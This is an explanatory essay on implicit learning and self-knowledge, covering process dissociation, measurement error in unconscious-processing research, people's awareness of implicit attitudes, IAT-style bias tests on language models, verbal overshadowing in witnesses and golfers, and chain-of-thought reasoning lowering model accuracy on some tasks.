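Larry Jacoby's process dissociation procedure, published in 1991, does not depend on people describing or rating their knowledge. It relies on the idea that people can choose whether to act on what they consciously know. Participants do the task twice. Under inclusion instructions they try to produce or choose what they learned, and under exclusion instructions they try to avoid it. (Experimenters can also ask a language model to name something and then to avoid it.)

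Let *C* be the probability that conscious knowledge settles the response, and *U* the probability that unconscious influences would favor the learned item when conscious knowledge does not settle it. Under inclusion, either can lead to the learned item:

*I* = *C* + *U*(1 − *C*)

Under exclusion, a person who consciously knows the item avoids it, so it gets through only when conscious knowledge fails:

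*E* = *U*(1 − *C*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *C* = *I* − *E*, and then *U* = *E*/(1 − *C*). Suppose someone chooses the legal string from a pair 70 percent of the time under inclusion and 45 percent under exclusion. Then *C* = 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25, and *U* = 0.45/0.75 = 0.60.

These estimates are valid only if *C* and *U* are each the same under both instructions and are independent of each other. Conscious knowledge must also give full control, so that nobody knowingly picks an item they were told to avoid. *U* also includes lucky guesses. Someone who knows nothing will choose the legal string half the time under either instruction, which gives *U* = 0.50, so the 0.60 in the example is only 0.10 above what guessing would produce.

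It could even arise without any unconscious knowledge. Avoiding what they have learned takes effort, so people may use less of their conscious knowledge under exclusion than under inclusion. Suppose that *U* is 0.50, which is chance, and that conscious knowledge settles 40 percent of choices under inclusion but only 10 percent under exclusion. Then *I* = 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.70 and *E* = 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45, the same scores as before.

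Barth, Stahl and Haider tested the assumptions of the process-dissociation procedure in tasks where people learn a repeating sequence, and found that they do not hold (*Assumptions of the Process-Dissociation Procedure Are Violated in Implicit Sequence Learning*, 2019). This matters more because Barth, in a doctoral thesis, calls process-dissociation studies the most convincing evidence so far that people have two kinds of sequence knowledge.

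In *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars*, Rohrmeier, Fu and Dienes (2012) used the procedure on a harder kind of grammar, one with clauses inside other clauses, which Reber's letter grammars lack. In "the dog that chased the cat barked", for example, a whole clause separates "dog" from its verb, "barked". They built four such grammars using nonsense words such as "wao" and "piu". About 80 students in Beijing heard 168 sentences while counting the words, and a control group heard ungrammatical sequences. Everyone then heard 66 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and chose the sentence in each pair that sounded familiar. In a second round, they chose the one that sounded unfamiliar.

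The instructions made little difference. When the alternative was a random sequence, one of the trained groups chose the grammatical sentence 78 percent of the time in the first round and 73 percent in the second. Rohrmeier and colleagues compared such scores directly rather than applying the formulas, which would give *C* = 0.05 and *U* = 0.77. The guessing criterion also suggested implicit knowledge. When trained participants said they were guessing in the first round, they were right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the controls.

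This is some of the best evidence for unconscious knowledge of something more complex than letter pairs. Participants remained sensitive to relationships between distant words even after the researchers controlled statistically for familiar word groups and patterns of repetition. But the two rounds always came in the same order, so participants who kept choosing the familiar sentence in the second round would have produced the same scores. It is also unclear what they had learned. The grammars depend on classes of words, roughly nouns and verbs, but when participants had to pick out two words of the same class from three, they were right 31 percent of the time, slightly below the 33 percent expected by chance. Rohrmeier and colleagues think the knowledge of classes was too deeply embedded in the task to be used elsewhere. A sceptic would cite the information criterion and say that participants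 may have learned something other than classes.

### Small samples and noisy tests

A newer criticism concerns statistics more than which questions people are asked. Much of it deals with contextual cuing, in which people search for a letter T among many Ls. Some layouts recur, and people learn to find the T faster in those, but afterwards they can hardly tell the recurring layouts from new ones. Researchers have often taken this as evidence of unconscious learning. They have also pointed out that people who show more awareness of the layouts do not gain more speed.

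Vadillo, Malejka and colleagues (2021), in *Raising awareness about measurement error in research on unconscious mental processes*, argue that neither observation means much in a typical experiment, which has about 16 participants and only 12 to 24 test questions. The problem with so few questions is low reliability. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people, and the rest is noise. Noise weakens any correlation:

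observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If awareness and learning have a true correlation of 0.6, and the tests have reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √0.15, or 0.23. With 16 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.50 to be statistically significant, so most such experiments would fail to detect this substantial relationship.

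Vadillo and colleagues estimate that a standard recognition test with 24 questions has a reliability of only about 0.16. In one of their experiments, with 104 participants, the observed correlation between search speed and recognition was 0.06, but after correction for noise, the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.33 to 0.62. They also simulated people for whom a single memory drove both measures. The average correlation was still only about 0.30 in one experiment and lower in two others.

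This undermines the argument for unconscious learning but does not show that the learning is conscious. Vadillo and colleagues pooled seven experiments with 1,383 participants, corrected for noise, and estimated the true correlation at 0.10, with an upper limit of about 0.23. If one body of conscious knowledge produced both effects, the correlation would probably be higher.

Small samples can also make an aware group look unaware. *Unconscious or underpowered?* examined a related task in which the target appears more often in some places than in others. It pooled earlier experiments and found signs of awareness that the separate experiments had been too small to detect.

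Some researchers try to solve the problem by excluding everyone who does well on the awareness test. But this method is vulnerable to regression to the mean, the tendency of people selected for an extreme score to score closer to average the next time. If a test has 20 two-choice questions and a researcher keeps everyone who scores 65 percent or less, a participant who knows enough to average 70 percent will still score low enough to be kept about 39 percent of the time. The "unaware" group then includes aware people, whose conscious knowledge can produce the effect the researcher attributes to unconscious processing.

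Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023), in *Progressing, not regressing*, examined 18 experiments on unconscious processing, most of which concerned stimuli that people could not consciously see. Only four had awareness tests with a reliability above 0.7, a common minimum. Low reliability can come from a bad test, but Yaron and colleagues explain that it can also come from a successful experiment. If every participant really is unaware, their scores differ only by luck, and luck on one half of the questions does not predict luck on the other half, so even a good test would have a reliability near zero.

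Lee, Berry and Shanks (2024), in *Kelley’s Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes*, extend the criticism to comparisons between items. Memory researchers often compare brain activity for studied words that a person fails to recognize with activity for new words that the person correctly calls new, and treat a difference as a sign of unconscious memory. The comparison is flawed because the studied words will tend to have stronger memories behind them, even though the person answers "new" both times. Lee, Berry and Shanks illustrate the problem by simulating two groups of people with true average scores of 60 and 40, on a test with a reliability of 0.5. The people in each group who scored close to 50 looked equal, but their true averages were 54.9 and 44.9.

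A clear effect on speed and a poor score on recognition can also come from the same information, so comparing the two can be misleading. Meyen, Vadillo and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for contextual cueing beyond explicit recognition*, illustrate this with the weights of newborn babies. Boys are on average about 100 grams heavier than girls, and anyone who weighs enough babies will find the difference. But individual weights vary so much, with a standard deviation of about 400 grams, that someone guessing a baby's sex from its weight will be right only about 55 percent of the time.

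A fair comparison has to put search times and participants' answers on the same scale. Meyen and colleagues used search times to guess whether each layout was old or new, counting fast searches as old, and compared the accuracy of these guesses with that of the participants' own answers. Across 20 studies of contextual cuing, none gave consistent evidence that search times contained more information than the answers did. This removes the usual argument for unconscious knowledge in that task. Grammar learning needs its own comparison, since judgments of letter strings are already right-or-wrong answers and don't have to be converted in this way.

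### Familiarity without an explanation

Recent work on language learning suggests that people may not be aware of everything they learn. In *Learning without awareness revisited and reconsidered*, Williams and Xue (2024) taught 90 people four invented words for "the". They told participants that two of the words were for near things and two for far things, but not that the choice also depended on whether the thing was alive. For example, "gi" went with a nearby dog and "ro" with a nearby vase. After 48 sentences, people who neither reported this rule nor recognized it when told still chose the correct word more often than chance in new combinations.

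Participants also said what they based each choice on. Those who were unaware of the rule beat chance when they said they were relying on intuition or memory, but not when they said they were guessing. Williams and Xue found no earlier study of this kind in which guesses were reliably above chance, although guesses did beat chance in the letter-string experiments of 1995. Williams and Xue also found that the similarity of the test items to the training items could explain the choices. Participants may have consciously felt that "gi" went with "bees" because the pairing resembled combinations they had heard, without having learned any rule about living things.

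It can also be a mistake to treat whatever people do report as evidence of conscious knowledge, as sceptics tend to. *Consciousness seeks simplicity*, a preprint on artificial grammar learning, describes two experiments with sequences of letters, faces or body movements. Participants reported more awareness of the basis for their decision when a test sequence contained repetitions, beyond any effect the repetitions had on the decision or its accuracy. The proposed explanation is that people lack access to the real basis of their judgment and attribute the judgment to the most noticeable feature. If that is right, some of the fragments people report are confabulations, though they may still be partly correct, since patterns of repetition do influence judgments of letter strings.

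The evidence for partial awareness is therefore strong. Learners can often recognize fragments of what they studied and consciously feel that one item is more familiar than another, but they are much worse at explaining where the feeling comes from. It is still contested whether people can acquire abstract rules and remain wholly unaware of them. In many of the experiments that seemed to show this, learners could have succeeded by relying only on fragments or on similarity to the items they had studied. The experiments with nested grammars are a promising exception, but they need a better test of what people learned.

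This weakens the first premise of the analogy. Many experiments show only that people did not state what they had learned when asked in a particular way, which does not establish that they could not. Even the timing of the question matters. When William Stanley and colleagues asked people running the simulated sugar factory to write instructions for someone else, the instructions became useful only about four blocks of trials after the writers' own performance had improved. An experimenter who stopped as soon as performance improved would have concluded that the knowledge was out of reach.

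The same caution applies to language models. A model that cannot answer "What rule did you learn?" may still be able to answer a question about a particular choice. Noise is easier to deal with in models than in people. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, raising its reliability from 0.3 to 0.7 takes between five and six times as many questions. People tire over that many questions and learn from the test itself, but a researcher can ask a model each question in a fresh conversation, as many times as needed, without changing its weights.

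## Do people know their implicit attitudes, and do models show the same split?

Many psychologists used to believe that people hold attitudes they cannot report, such as a preference for white faces in someone who sincerely rejects racism. In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues tested this by asking people what their hidden attitudes were. The answers were surprisingly accurate, and psychologists still disagree about how people arrived at them.

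### How sorting speed becomes a score

Greenwald and Banaji (1995), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, did much to establish the belief that people are unaware of their implicit attitudes. They defined an implicit attitude, roughly, as a trace of past experience that affects how favorably a person judges something, although the person does not recognize the trace by introspection or misidentifies it. They took the idea from memory research, which found that people who have glanced at a list of words tend to use those words later to complete word fragments, even when they cannot recall or recognize the list. If attitudes can work the same way, questionnaires will miss them, because questionnaires rely on people to introspect and report accurately.

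Greenwald and Banaji had no good way to measure such attitudes in individuals. The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald and two colleagues published in 1998, tries to do so by timing how fast people sort things. Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, used a version about baked goods. In one block of 40 trials, participants pressed one key for bread or a positive word and another key for croissants or a negative word. In another block, croissants shared a key with the positive words instead. Someone who prefers croissants will usually find the second arrangement easier. In simplified form, the score is

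*D* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂)/*s*

where *M*₁ is the average response time when bread goes with positive words, *M*₂ is the average when croissants do, and *s* is the standard deviation of the response times in both blocks. If the averages are 850 and 700 milliseconds and *s* is 300, then *D* is 0.5, a preference for croissants. By convention, a score between −0.15 and 0.15 means little or no preference.

Scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) for social groups correlate only weakly with the attitudes people state, usually between 0.2 and 0.3. Many researchers concluded that people were unaware of whatever the test was measuring.

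### Predicting one's own score

Hahn and colleagues explained to participants how a spontaneous reaction can differ from a considered attitude, then asked them to predict their results on five tests they were about to take. The tests compared Asian, Black and Latino people with white people, celebrities with regular people, and children with adults. For a typical participant, the correlation between the five predictions and the five scores was 0.65.

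Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, pooled 17 exact replications and found that participants predicted their implicit attitudes accurately in every one. The average correlation between predicted and measured attitudes was 0.56 after a correction for skew. It was higher in laboratory studies (0.61) than online (0.37), and higher for students (0.60) than for the general public (0.36). Hahn ran or closely supervised all 17 studies, so independent replications would be useful.

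People can predict IAT scores that barely correlate with their stated attitudes, partly because predicting a score and stating an attitude involve different questions. Someone may briefly feel uneasy about a group, reject the feeling as unfair, and truthfully report warm feelings toward the group. The baked-goods study supports this explanation. Stated liking alone predicted IAT scores with a coefficient of 0.30. When the analysis also included people's predictions, their coefficient was 0.40 and the one for stated liking fell to 0.01, so the predictions already captured what stated liking had in common with the scores.

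The other part of the explanation is statistical. Hahn's method compares predictions within each person, whereas studies of stated attitudes usually compare different people. Suppose Ann scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on three tests, Ben scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and both predict "none, slight, moderate". Each ranked their own biases correctly. But on any single test they made the same prediction and got different scores, so a comparison between people shows no relationship.

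Something like this happens with real participants. For social groups, Goedderz and Hahn found an average coefficient of 0.52 within people but only 0.21 between them. For baked goods the two figures were 0.41 and 0.39. Participants would freely predict a strong preference for cake, but they rarely went beyond "slightly more positive" for a racial group, even when their scores were just as extreme. (Noise in the test lowers all these figures.)

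Making the predictions also seems to change what people will admit. Across six studies in *Facing one's implicit biases*, Hahn and Gawronski found that people who had predicted their scores stated attitudes closer to those scores and were more willing to acknowledge being racially biased. So at least some of the original gap between stated attitudes and scores must have come from inattention or reluctance.

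### Introspection or a good guess

A participant could predict the usual pattern of bias just by knowing the culture. To test for this, Goedderz and Hahn replaced each participant's predictions with those of a randomly chosen stranger, 1,000 times. For social groups, the stranger's predictions did fairly well, with an average coefficient of 0.42. But when the analysis included both sets of predictions, the participant's own had a coefficient of 0.43 and the stranger's 0.22. For baked goods, where tastes vary more, the figures were 0.39 and 0.06. In *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (2022), Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn also found that people predicted their own gender stereotypes better than strangers did.

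Blandfort and Pawar made a similar comparison between language models, in which the "strangers" did at least as well as the model itself. People therefore pass a test of privileged access that those models failed.

However, people also know their own stated attitudes, which a stranger does not. Someone who knows that they love cake can predict a pro-cake score without sensing any spontaneous reaction. Morris and Kurdi have studied such predictions in large samples since 2023. *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation* (Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris, 2026), the most informative of these studies, reports eight experiments with 6,794 people. The experiments introduced participants to unfamiliar targets and pushed their implicit and explicit evaluations of those targets in opposite directions. Participants were often wrong about which way their implicit evaluations had moved. An earlier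 version of the paper, *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, reports that predictions and scores were related at 0.35 among people whose two evaluations agreed in direction, but at only 0.06 among those whose evaluations did not.

Nudler, Morris and Kurdi, in *The Explicit Anchor*, found a similar result with nonsense words and 3,182 people. Participants predicted their implicit evaluations accurately when their explicit evaluations went in the same direction, and did worse than chance when they didn't. The researchers conclude that people make these predictions by starting from what they consciously think of something and adjusting for whatever else they know, such as how others in their culture see it.

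This is good evidence that people rely on their explicit attitudes when they have little else to go on, but it is less clear that they do so for attitudes they have held for years. A preference that an experimenter created minutes ago may not produce a noticeable feeling, whereas most people have had plenty of chances to notice how they react to cake. Relying on stated liking alone also doesn't easily explain why predictions in the baked-goods study remained informative after Goedderz and Hahn controlled for liking. But they controlled for liking and for strangers' predictions in separate analyses, so a participant who combined their own stated liking with what strangers could guess might pass both checks without any introspection. People evidently know something about their implicit attitudes, but nobody has yet shown how.

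### Having an attitude, its origin and its effects

Someone can be aware of having an attitude without knowing where it came from or how it affects their behavior. The prediction studies mainly test whether people know they have the attitude. Participants did not have to explain why they react as they do to celebrities or croissants. Predicting one's speed on a sorting task does show awareness of one effect, but participants make that prediction only after an experimenter has explained the task. A manager who can make that prediction may still not notice the same reaction influencing a hiring decision.

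Greenwald and Banaji's 1995 theory was mostly concerned with the origins and effects of implicit attitudes. They wrote that a person may notice a reaction but mislabel it, and that this mistake can influence a judgment. Hahn's results contradict the popular idea that people are completely unaware of their implicit attitudes, but much of the 1995 theory could still be true.

### Word pairs and workshops

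Language models also seem to have attitudes that differ from the ones they state. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the IAT for them, using the models' choices of words instead of reaction times. In one version, the prompt lists academic subjects and asks the model to write "girl" or "boy" after each. The score is

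bias = *p* + *q* − 1

where *p* is the share of the "girl" words that fit the stereotype and *q* is the share of the "boy" words that do. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. In one reply, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave "girl" five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" the reverse, so its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

A second test measured stereotyping in the model's decisions. For example, the model wrote profiles of a married couple, Ben and Julia, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on management and which should lead one on weddings. The score is the proportion of decisions that follow the stereotype, so 0.5 is neutral.

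Bai and colleagues gave both tests to eight models, with 33,600 prompts covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On each test, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21, though the bias on sexual orientation favored gay people. In the team's main replication of the word test, run in 2024, the average score was 0.24. GPT-4 scored 0.39, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 0.41, and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 0.03. These models are now several generations old.

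GPT-4 looked almost unbiased when the questions were direct. On ambiguous questions about who had behaved badly, it correctly answered 98 percent of the time that there was not enough information. It overwhelmingly rejected statements such as "women are bad at managing people", but it still tended to give Ben the management workshop. It was also less biased when it judged one person at a time than when it divided two roles between two people.

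GPT-4's score on the word test also predicted its decisions, with each one-point rise multiplying the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But for this analysis GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so the word list it had already produced could have influenced its decision.

Some of the most extreme scores may overstate the models' bias. In the main replication, GPT-4 scored 0.998, almost the maximum, when it paired pleasant and unpleasant words with "white" and "black", but −0.003 when it paired them with family names typical of each group. Part of the first score may therefore come from the ordinary associations of the colors. Those associations cannot fully explain racial bias in the models, because GPT-4 also favored applicants with white-sounding names for higher-status jobs.

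### Lack of access or training to disavow?

These results do not show that the models have biases they cannot see, because a model that rejects a stereotype has not been asked how it would pair the words. Concluding otherwise would repeat the mistake that researchers made with the IAT. The model's statement may accurately describe what it would say about women managers without being a prediction of what it would do with Ben and Julia. Bai and colleagues themselves warn that measuring a bias indirectly does not show that it is unconscious.

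When asked to review its own answers, GPT-4 flagged very few of them. However, the review used categories from content moderation, such as harassment, hate and violence. Pairing "literature" with "girl" fits none of these, so the model could have recognized the stereotype and still not flagged it. *Could you be wrong* (2025) proposes asking the model afterwards how its answer might be mistaken, which is a more relevant question. Even a good reply would not show privileged access, since anyone can spot the pattern by reading the list of pairs.

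There is more evidence that training to disavow bias contributes to the gap. Early language models often expressed stereotypes openly, and developers trained later ones not to. The models that Bai and colleagues tested refused about 20 percent of the decision prompts but none of the word lists, as one would expect if the training takes effect mainly when a request looks sensitive. The model can also partly control the pairings. When the researchers added an instruction to treat all groups equally, GPT-4's average score fell from 0.40 to 0.24.

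Training may also create a real lack of access. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked inside models and found that those trained to behave well often fail to represent race internally, which increases their implicit bias. If a model does not represent that a prompt concerns race, nothing prompts it to apply what it has learned about fairness, and it has nothing about race to report. Race would then be unrepresented content, like the delay between a sound's arrival at a listener's two ears, except that the training meant to remove the bias would have caused the missing representation.

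The human experiments suggest a better test, in which researchers ask a model to predict its word pairings and decisions before it makes them. They could then check whether its predictions are more accurate than other models' predictions, and whether they add any information beyond its stated attitudes. Familiar stereotypes would not work well here, because any model can guess them from its training text. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can also form new biases as they explore. These would be more useful, for the same reason that Kurdi and colleagues chose unfamiliar targets. The model could not predict them from common knowledge, and no developer would have trained it to deny them specifically.

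## Does putting a skill into words change how well it is performed?

People who had predicted their implicit attitudes were more willing to admit to them afterwards, so a question about oneself can affect later answers, and it may also affect performance. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported that people who described a face in words became worse at recognizing it. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing and have since looked for it in wine tasting, map reading and golf.

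### The bank robber

Participants in the 1990 study watched a video of a simulated bank robbery. Half then wrote a description of the robber, while the others did an unrelated writing task. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of a lineup of photographs. Those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to choose correctly. In another experiment, with a longer gap between the description and the lineup, the difference was 22 points.

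These samples were small. The 95 percent confidence interval for the second result ran from less than one point to 44 points. A 2001 meta-analysis found an average effect of about 12 points, but that may have been too high, because the published studies contained more statistically significant results than such small samples should produce.

In *Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya and Aucoin, 2014), researchers from 31 laboratories repeated the experiment with Schooler's original video. Their protocol mistakenly had participants describe the robber straight after the video, then do a crossword for 20 minutes before seeing the lineup. Describing the robber lowered accuracy by 4.0 points (confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). After one laboratory noticed the mistake, 22 of the teams ran the experiment again with the crossword first, then the description, and the lineup immediately afterwards.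 This time describing the robber lowered accuracy by 16.3 points (12.1 to 20.5), and every laboratory found a decrease.

Verbal overshadowing is therefore real, but its size depends heavily on timing. Moving the crossword changed both the delay between the robbery and the description and the delay between the description and the lineup, so it is unclear which one matters. If the effect requires a lineup immediately after the description, it will seldom affect real witnesses, who rarely see one that soon. If it only requires a delay before the description, it could affect most of them.

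### Why a description might do harm

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler originally proposed that describing a face creates a verbal memory that overshadows the visual one. "Brown hair, thin lips" fits many people, so a witness who relies on those words will be worse at recognizing the face. If so, the poorest descriptions should do the most harm. But Schooler (2002), in *Verbalization Produces a Transfer Inappropriate Processing Shift*, acknowledged that the quality of a description often has little relation to how well people recognize the face. Describing one thing can also interfere with memory for a different thing, which is hard to explain if the harm comes from an inaccurate description of the thing being remembered.

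Schooler came to favor another explanation, in which describing something shifts people into a way of thinking that is poorly suited to recognizing it. A witness who has just listed a robber's features may keep examining features one at a time, although faces are easier to recognize as wholes. Schooler cites evidence that other tasks requiring attention to features do similar harm, and that a non-verbal task can reverse the harm done by describing. This reversal would not be possible if the description had overwritten the visual memory.

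The timing in the replication fits this explanation, since a 20-minute break may be long enough for the unsuitable mode to wear off. But the participants who had the break also described the robber from a fresher memory, so they may have written better descriptions. In that case, the original explanation also predicts the smaller effect.

A third possibility is that describing a face makes people more cautious. Participants could answer that the robber was "not present", and those who had written descriptions seem to have leaned toward that answer. Among participants who made a mistake, the share who picked a wrong face was 11.5 percentage points lower after a description in the first replication and 15.5 points lower in the second. The robber was in every lineup, so "not present" was always wrong, and greater caution would have lowered scores even if memory was intact. Alogna and colleagues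 point out that a distorted memory could produce the same pattern. They recommend adding lineups without the robber, where caution would help.

Caution is a less plausible explanation for motor skills, because a golfer cannot decline to answer.

### Attention to one's own movements

In *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (2002), Beilock, Carr and colleagues asked 21 experienced golfers to putt a ball so that it stopped on a target less than two meters away. In one condition, the golfers said "stop" when the club finished its swing. In the other, they listened to tones and said "tone" whenever they heard a particular one. Both conditions required them to speak, but only the first required attention to the swing. The ball stopped an average of 19.4 centimeters from the target when they attended to the swing and 13.7 centimeters when they listened for tones, compared with 15.1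 centimeters in practice.

A second experiment compared ten novice and ten experienced soccer players, all right-footed, who dribbled a ball around cones using one foot at a time. In one condition, they said which side of the foot had just touched the ball whenever they heard a tone. In the other, they repeated a particular word each time they heard it in a recorded list. The table gives their average times in seconds.

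| | Practice | Attending to the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced players, right foot | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced players, left foot | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |
| Novices, right foot | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novices, left foot | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |

Paying attention to the foot slowed the experienced players only when they used their better foot. It helped them when they used their weaker foot, as it helped the novices. The effect therefore depends on how well someone has learned the particular movement rather than on their overall expertise.

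The usual explanation is that beginners hold the steps of a movement in working memory and attend to them one by one. Practice joins the steps into a routine that runs without attention. When a skilled performer attends to one part of the routine, the routine breaks up into separate steps again, which makes it slower and allows errors between steps. Attention doesn't disrupt beginners in this way because they haven't yet formed a routine.

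Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr had already explained choking under pressure in a similar way. In an experiment that Scientific American reported in 2001, they trained 54 novices to putt well. One group practiced normally, another practiced while doing a distracting task, and a third practiced in front of a camera, expecting a golf professional to review the video. Practicing in front of the camera prevented choking, but practicing with a distraction did not. This fits the idea that choking comes from too much self-attention, and it suggests that people can get used to that attention.

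Skilled players can evidently think about some aspects of their technique without harm. In *The effects of conscious processing on golf putting proficiency and kinematics*, Toner and Moran found that expert golfers holed as many putts as before when they deliberately adjusted their stroke, although its timing changed. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, more and less skilled golfers who thought aloud reported similar numbers of thoughts about the mechanics of their movements. Announcing the end of a swing has no use in golf, so the harm in Beilock and Carr's experiments may come partly from making people monitor something they would normally ignore.

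### Describing a putt afterwards

These experiments concern attention during a movement, which need not involve words. In *Novice motor performance*, Chauvel, Maquestiaux and colleagues (2012) distinguish this from describing a movement after making it, which Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson studied in 2008. Flegal and Anderson had 80 golfers practice a 183-centimeter putt until they holed three in a row. The golfers then spent five minutes either describing what they remembered of their putting or doing an unrelated verbal task, and tried to hole three in a row again. Among the more skilled half, who averaged about 42 strokes over nine holes, those who had described their putting needed twice as many putts as those who had done the unrelated task. Describing it made no significant difference to the less skilled half, who averaged about 55 strokes.

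One explanation is that the less skilled golfers did not yet have much knowledge beyond what they could say. A wine-tasting study by Joseph Melcher and Schooler found a similar pattern. Describing a wine made people with intermediate experience worse at recognizing it later. It did not impair recognition in novices, who could neither tell wines apart nor describe them well, or in experts, who could do both. If the impairment comes from a gap between skill and vocabulary, people who often talk about their skill should be less affected. In the University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?*, Anderson suggested the same about golf professionals.

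Chauvel and colleagues tested 80 people who had never played golf. Half learned to putt from short distances, where they made few mistakes and had little reason to think about technique. The rest started farther from the hole, missed about half their putts, and tried more strategies. Half of each group then wrote about their putting for three minutes, after which everyone took 40 putts from a new, intermediate distance.

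Writing about the skill had no significant effect on beginners who had learned to putt with few mistakes, although they presumably relied more on knowledge they could not state and so should have been harmed most by overshadowing. Among those who had learned with many mistakes, people who did not write improved from 24.8 successful putts to 30.5, while those who did improved only from 26.3 to 28.8. Chauvel and colleagues suggest that writing distorted the explicit knowledge these learners were relying on. However, a direct comparison found no significant difference in the effect of writing between the two ways of learning. The experiment is better evidence that writing does not help beginners than that it harms one kind of beginner more.

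### Searching for rules in letter strings

In 1976 Arthur Reber reported that people learned an artificial grammar less well when he told them to look for rules. Later studies have only sometimes replicated this result. Chan, for example, found no difference in accuracy.

The results depend partly on whether the grammar has rules that people can find. Robert Mathews and colleagues, who had learners write instructions for others, also tried a grammar in which each letter in the first half of a string determined the letter at the matching position in the second half. For instance, a T in first place might require an X in fifth. Looking for rules helped people learn this grammar, while memorizing strings taught them very little. Reber's grammars have no such compact rule, so someone searching for one is likely to settle on a rule that is too simple.

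The same thing happens outside grammar learning. Asking people to explain what they observe helps them discover broad, simple patterns. But when Joseph Williams and colleagues (2013) gave people categories with exceptions, those who had to explain each example learned more slowly and made more errors.

Searching for rules changes how people study, so those who perform poorly afterwards may only have learned less. Fallshore and Schooler (1993), in *Post-encoding Verbalization Impairs Transfer on Artifical Grammar Tasks*, avoided this problem by asking people to describe the grammar after they had finished studying. These people still performed worse than those who had not described it, so the description must have interfered with their memory of the strings or with how they used that memory.

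### Chain of thought on the same tasks

A language model can also put things into words before answering, by writing a chain of thought. This usually improves its answers, especially in mathematics and other symbolic problems. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used the psychology of deliberation to look for exceptions. They tested models with and without a chain of thought on six tasks on which people do worse when they think in words.

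The grammar task used 100 grammars and 4,400 questions. In each question, a model saw 15 legal strings and had to judge whether a new one belonged with them. In the face task, a model saw a computer-generated face and had to find the same person among five faces that all fitted the same verbal description. The third task adapted the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Models had to learn the categories of ten vehicles over repeated rounds with feedback. One feature predicted the category 80 percent of the time, and each vehicle's license plate identified it perfectly.

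The table gives the results first without a chain of thought, then with one. Guessing would score 50 percent on the strings and 20 percent on the faces.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, percent correct | 87.5 → 64.4 | 70.7 → 62.7 | 65.9 → 67.7 | 68.0 → 62.0 |
| Faces, percent correct | 64.0 → 51.2 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 97.8 → 94.8 | 66.0 → 54.6 |
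| Vehicles, rounds needed | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 | not tested |

The most quoted figure is a loss of 36.3 points on the letter strings, but it compares two models. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, scored 57.7 percent on a sample of the questions, while GPT-4o scored 94.0 percent on the same sample without reasoning. The 23-point loss when GPT-4o reasoned before answering is better evidence because the model stayed the same.

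The vehicle results show most clearly why reasoning hurt performance. When GPT-4o reasoned, it stayed at about eight correct vehicles out of ten, the score from following the 80 percent rule and ignoring the exceptions, even though the correct answers from earlier rounds were still in its prompt. When Liu and colleagues firmly instructed the models to match license plates, reasoning no longer did any harm. So the models could solve the task while reasoning, but by default reasoning led them to look for a general rule, as it does with people.

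The other three tasks turned out differently:

- People get worse at spotting a contradiction after trying to explain how both statements could be true. GPT-4o improved from 53 to 94 percent on one set of such statements, though Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus did slightly worse. The people in the original study had no training in logic, whereas models have read a great deal of it.
- People judge the water level in a tilted glass better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. Reasoning made no significant difference to the models, which probably have no comparable ability to imagine movement.
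- People choose worse apartments when they deliberate over dozens of facts they have seen only briefly. Most of the models chose better after reasoning. All the facts were in the prompt, so the models did not need to remember them.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the human effects may have disappeared because they had to adapt the tasks. The same caution applies to the effects that seemed to carry over. In the grammar task, people judge new strings from memory, whereas the models had the studied strings in front of them. The models were finding a pattern in the prompt that training had not built into their weights. The experiment is therefore closer to telling people to search for rules than to asking skilled golfers about their putting.

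### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

The models that Liu and colleagues tested are now several generations old. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the same kind of loss on a wider range of pattern-finding problems. They tested 16 models on nine sets of problems, where each problem had a few worked examples and a new case to solve. On average, the models were 5.1 percentage points more accurate when they answered directly than when they reasoned first.

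In one experiment testing why reasoning lowered accuracy, models recited Shakespeare's sonnets or counted down from a large number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this irrelevant text got longer, so part of the loss comes from putting more text between the examples and the answer. But on two sets of problems, models did better after irrelevant text than after their own reasoning, even when the irrelevant text was longer, so the content of the reasoning must have done some harm as well.

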